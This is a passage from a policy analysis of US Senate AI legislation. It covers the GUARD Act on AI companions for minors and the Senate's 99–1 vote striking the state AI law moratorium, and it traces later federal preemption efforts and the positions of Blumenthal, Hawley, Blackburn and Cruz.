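ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) also addresses parental permission, arguing that parents should be able to decide for their own children and that a blanket ban ignores the difference between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old. At the committee meeting on April 30, 2026, Hawley called the bill "a common sense, targeted, tailored effort", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Blumenthal told his colleagues at the meeting to expect objections based on the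 First Amendment and "free enterprise", and urged them to listen to parents. Neither reply really deals with ITIF's point. The parents who spoke to the senators had good reason to want a ban, but other parents might reasonably want to allow a 16-year-old some supervised use.

The committee narrowed the bill considerably before approving it unanimously. EFF had warned that the original definition of a companion would easily cover general-purpose tools like ChatGPT. The original bill also required age checks for every chatbot, while the amended version requires them only for companions. But a general chatbot that someone confides in for months might still qualify as a companion, because the amended definition includes "interactions involving emotional disclosures". EFF still opposes the bill, arguing that the penalties, raised from an original maximum of $100,000, would lead small developers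 in particular to block younger users or remove conversational features. It also objects to the age checks on privacy grounds. The bill would limit how much age data companies could collect and forbid them to sell it, but adults would still have to prove their age to use a companion.

The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticized the bill's criminal provisions, and the amendments also addressed part of that complaint. The original bill made it a crime to design or develop a chatbot that posed a risk of soliciting minors into sexually explicit conduct. The new version drops design and development, and requires that the chatbot actually engage minors in such conduct. It still lacks the safe harbor the Reason Foundation wanted for developers who test their systems and fix the problems they find. This is a real weakness, because a company whose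 tests show that its chatbot very occasionally encourages self-harm would not know how rare such responses must be before it could release the chatbot without being reckless.

Representatives Moore and Foushee introduced a House version, which Representative Foushee's office (2026) announced on the day of the committee vote. The Senate bill has been on the calendar since May 11, 2026, which makes it eligible for a floor vote, but no vote seems to have taken place. Another Senate committee has since advanced four competing proposals on children's online safety, some of which deal with chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicts a clash between those proposals and the House's package.

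### Different reasons for the same bills

Hawley usually talks about large companies taking something from ordinary people. When he and Blumenthal introduced the data bill, he said AI companies were "robbing the American people blind" and talked about artists, writers and workers. Blumenthal talked about consumers' control of their data and did not mention copyright. On the testing bill, Hawley led with national security, while Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed out products that were "unsafe for the public" without basic testing, as a consumer protection lawyer might about a car or a drug.

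The two men probably differ partly because they are addressing different audiences. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* reports that Hawley, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, wants to persuade Republicans that child safety, jobs and electricity bills are reasons to oppose Big Tech. He and Blumenthal sound much alike when they talk about children. Hawley told Axios that talking to parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act, and Blumenthal cited similar conversations as a reason for the GUARD Act.

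Their reasons could still lead them to disagree about preemption. Hawley's argument from individual rights does not depend on who protects those rights, so a federal law that gave people strong rights against AI companies might address his concerns even if it overrode state laws. Blumenthal would have more reason to object, because he also values state lawsuits as a check on companies. They have not had to choose so far, because none of their three bills would stop a state from protecting people more strongly than federal law does.

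## How the Senate came to vote 99–1, and what the vote settled

On June 27, 2025, four days before the vote, Blackburn was still planning to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with exemptions instead. By the night of June 30 she had abandoned the deal, and a few hours later the Senate removed the whole provision.

### Two rival amendments

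Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement", according to the Congressional Record. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favored the pause, described it as a much-needed response to "over 1,000 AI-related laws" across the country (R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*). Most of these were apparently still bills. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which also criticized the result, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending.

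Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", meaning that it would give AI and social media companies another shield against lawsuits and state regulation. She also said it did nothing to protect children or consumers (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). The second claim was an exaggeration, because the text exempted child safety laws by name. Companies would have tested the exemption's limits in court, however.

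On June 30 Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, urged senators to vote for it and against the compromise, which it thought would still leave workers exposed to abuses of AI for five years (*Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban*). A media ministry of the United Church of Christ also rejected the compromise, and the Writers Guild of America East asked people to call their senators. Cantwell's committee staff published both statements in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

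Late that night Blackburn withdrew her support. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to CFO Dive.

Senator Marsha Blackburn gave a fuller explanation on July 1, in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). She said that until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework", it could not stop states from protecting their people. But the deal she had made two days earlier did not meet this condition, because it would have paused state laws for five years whether or not Congress passed such legislation. Her condition is therefore better evidence of what she would accept later than of why she changed her mind on June 30.

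### How many Republicans it took

By then the Senate was in a vote-a-rama, the last stage of reconciliation. The rules limit debate on a reconciliation bill but not the number of amendments, so senators vote on one amendment after another, with very short speeches in between, until no one offers any more. This one lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. A vote-a-rama lets the minority party force votes on provisions that the majority would rather not discuss, and the moratorium was an obvious target.

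An amendment to strike the moratorium needed only a simple majority. Democrats and the two independents who sit with them had 47 votes, so they needed four Republicans if every senator voted. Three would have produced a tie, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it. Amendments on school vouchers, aviation safety and the White House budget office all failed 50–50 during the same session, according to the floor log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

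Republicans Hawley, Paul and Blackburn had already asked Thune to drop the moratorium. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska cosponsored Blackburn's amendment, and several news reports name Susan Collins of Maine as another backer. If Murkowski and Collins would have voted to strike the moratorium whatever Blackburn did, its opponents had 51 votes without her. But it is unclear whether either had decided to do so before the deal collapsed, or whether it might have satisfied them.

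Cruz said afterwards that the compromise "would have passed easily", but this seems doubtful, because it could have won at most 51 votes if all the Democrats, Hawley and Paul had voted against it. Still, a majority for the compromise would have made the moratorium harder to remove. Thune had scheduled the vote on the compromise before the vote to strike, so uneasy Republicans could have supported a milder pause first and then argued that it had dealt with their concerns.

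### Before dawn on July 1

Cruz began speaking at 4:04 a.m. He complained that the other side had backed out of an agreement, and told his colleagues that in the Senate "your word is your currency". He then withdrew the compromise, which left only Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, whose operative text was "Strike section 40012".

Cruz suggested a voice vote, in which senators call out together and the clerk does not record how each senator voted. He said he recognized that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter.

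Blackburn wanted a recorded vote. In her speech, she said the Senate had proven unable to legislate on emerging technology, citing its failure to pass measures such as online privacy rules and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. She said states had passed such laws and were protecting children and entertainers. At 4:24 a.m., the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only no vote.

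The Congressional Record dates the vote to June 30, because the Senate had not adjourned overnight. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill just after noon on July 1, 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day.

### Blumenthal's part in the amendment

Blumenthal voted for Amendment 2814, but there is no good evidence that he sponsored it. At least one later summary lists him among the senators behind it, but the filed text and the clerk's floor announcement name only Blackburn and Cantwell. The Congressional Record also lists Klobuchar, Murkowski and New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim as cosponsors who joined the same day.

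News reports have been fairly imprecise about who sponsored the amendment. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) says that Collins and Markey submitted it with Blackburn and Cantwell, but neither Collins nor Markey appears in those official lists. Markey at least had a strong claim to credit, because he and Cantwell had already filed an amendment to do the same thing. Blumenthal may also have helped behind the scenes, but nothing in the official documents suggests it, and only Cruz and Blackburn spoke before the vote.

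During the vote-a-rama, Blumenthal moved to send the whole bill to the Armed Services Committee with instructions that did not concern AI. The motion failed 47–53, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). The Senate did not consider the amendment that Hawley had said he and Blumenthal were preparing. By the early hours of July 1 they no longer needed it, since Blackburn's amendment would do the same thing and had a Republican sponsor who had just abandoned the compromise.

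### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as did Rounds, who had made the fullest case for the moratorium in May, and Britt, who had worried about losing the AI race to China. They had not necessarily changed their minds. Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and the result was certain, a vote to keep the moratorium could not have saved it and would only have put a senator on record against governors and attorneys general from their own party.

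The next roll call, thirteen minutes later, was much more typical of the night. The Senate rejected an amendment on wind and solar tax credits 53–47, exactly on party lines. If Republican leaders had fought for the moratorium, the vote on it would probably have been close too. Even Tillis's vote is hard to interpret, because he did not explain it on the floor.

The moratorium could not survive in that bill, but the vote does not show that 99 senators opposed preemption. Blackburn had said she would accept preemption after Congress passed federal protections. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it would allow senators to work on a "new federal framework" for AI.

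### What decided it

Cruz blamed "outside interests". He said that China hated the deal, and so did California governor Gavin Newsom, teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and "radical leftwing groups" that wanted to use state laws to impose "woke AI". Their opposition is unlikely to explain why Blackburn, a conservative Republican, abandoned a deal that Trump supported.

Blackburn herself cited other people, telling the Senate that she regretted not finding a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and "House Members who have expressed concern". Many of the state officials who objected were Republicans, including 17 governors. Her state's attorney general, Skrmetti, had warned about the moratorium on June 18 and publicly thanked her after the vote. More than 260 state lawmakers also signed a letter against the provision, according to MeriTalk's *Senate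 Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

The timing is a problem for this explanation, because state officials had been objecting since May and Blackburn still made a deal on June 29. Over the next day, however, opponents read the compromise and rejected it. If she had hoped the exemptions would satisfy them, she knew by Monday night that they had not. Her complaint that the language was unacceptable to the people it was meant to protect fits this well.

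The House members she mentioned may also have mattered. The budget bill had to return to the House, which eventually passed it by only four votes, so a few Republicans angry about the moratorium could have endangered the whole bill. This gave Republican leaders a reason to drop the provision, though none seems to have said so publicly.

Some evidence suggests that populist conservatives and parents influenced the vote. Blackburn warned that the provision could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and said she had long worked with parents trying to protect their children online. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium alongside the liberal Center for American Progress. But the effect of these groups is hard to separate from that of the state officials, who were making many of the same arguments at the same time. In *Senate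 Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), EPIC, which had campaigned against the provision, thanked Markey, Blackburn, Cantwell and Collins for their leadership.

The Democrats' votes were predictable but essential. If five or six Democrats had supported the moratorium for the sake of innovation, as some might have if they shared Governor Lamont's worries about fifty sets of rules, four Republican rebels would not have been enough to defeat it. Blumenthal's vote mattered in this sense, as did those of the other 46 members of the Democratic caucus. Blackburn's reversal then probably turned a close vote into a lopsided one, but it is less clear that she alone saved the state laws, since the opponents may have had 51 votes without her.

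The result was also a defeat for the largest technology companies, which had pushed for the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. They and their allies in Congress soon tried again.

### Later attempts at preemption

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep working towards preemption. The first serious attempt came in late 2025, when supporters tried to add it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and to which members often try to attach unrelated measures. The bill became law on December 18 without preemption. In *Senator Blumenthal* (2025), a weekly review from his office, Blumenthal welcomed the Senate's passage of the final bill, parts of which he had championed on the Armed Services Committee. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the attempt to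 add preemption.

Trump had by then issued a December executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so MeriTalk's description of the order as having preempted them is too strong. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and, like Cruz's text, used broadband money to pressure states. It also called for a single national framework, which only Congress could enact. Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would undo the order. It is unclear whether Blumenthal has taken a position on either, though his defense of state lawsuits suggests he would prefer the bill to the order.

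Blackburn then drafted a national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft is nearly 300 pages long and would preempt state laws while adding federal protections for children, creators, conservatives and communities, including KOSA. Although she had led the effort to strike the moratorium, the draft is consistent with what she said in July 2025, when she objected to preemption without federal protections. As far as is known, Blumenthal has not publicly endorsed accepting preemption in exchange for such protections.

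A different draft, from June 2026, would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Blumenthal does not seem to have addressed it directly. The closest he came was saying on a press call that month that preemption should have no part in a package on children's safety. A shorter pause would presumably not have changed his mind, since it would still have stopped states from enforcing their laws.

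The September 2026 Senate draft offered much stronger federal rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Blumenthal does not appear to have said whether he would support it, and the talks soon stalled.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Blumenthal's position on them is unclear, but he could support any of the three without giving up the state protections he has defended.
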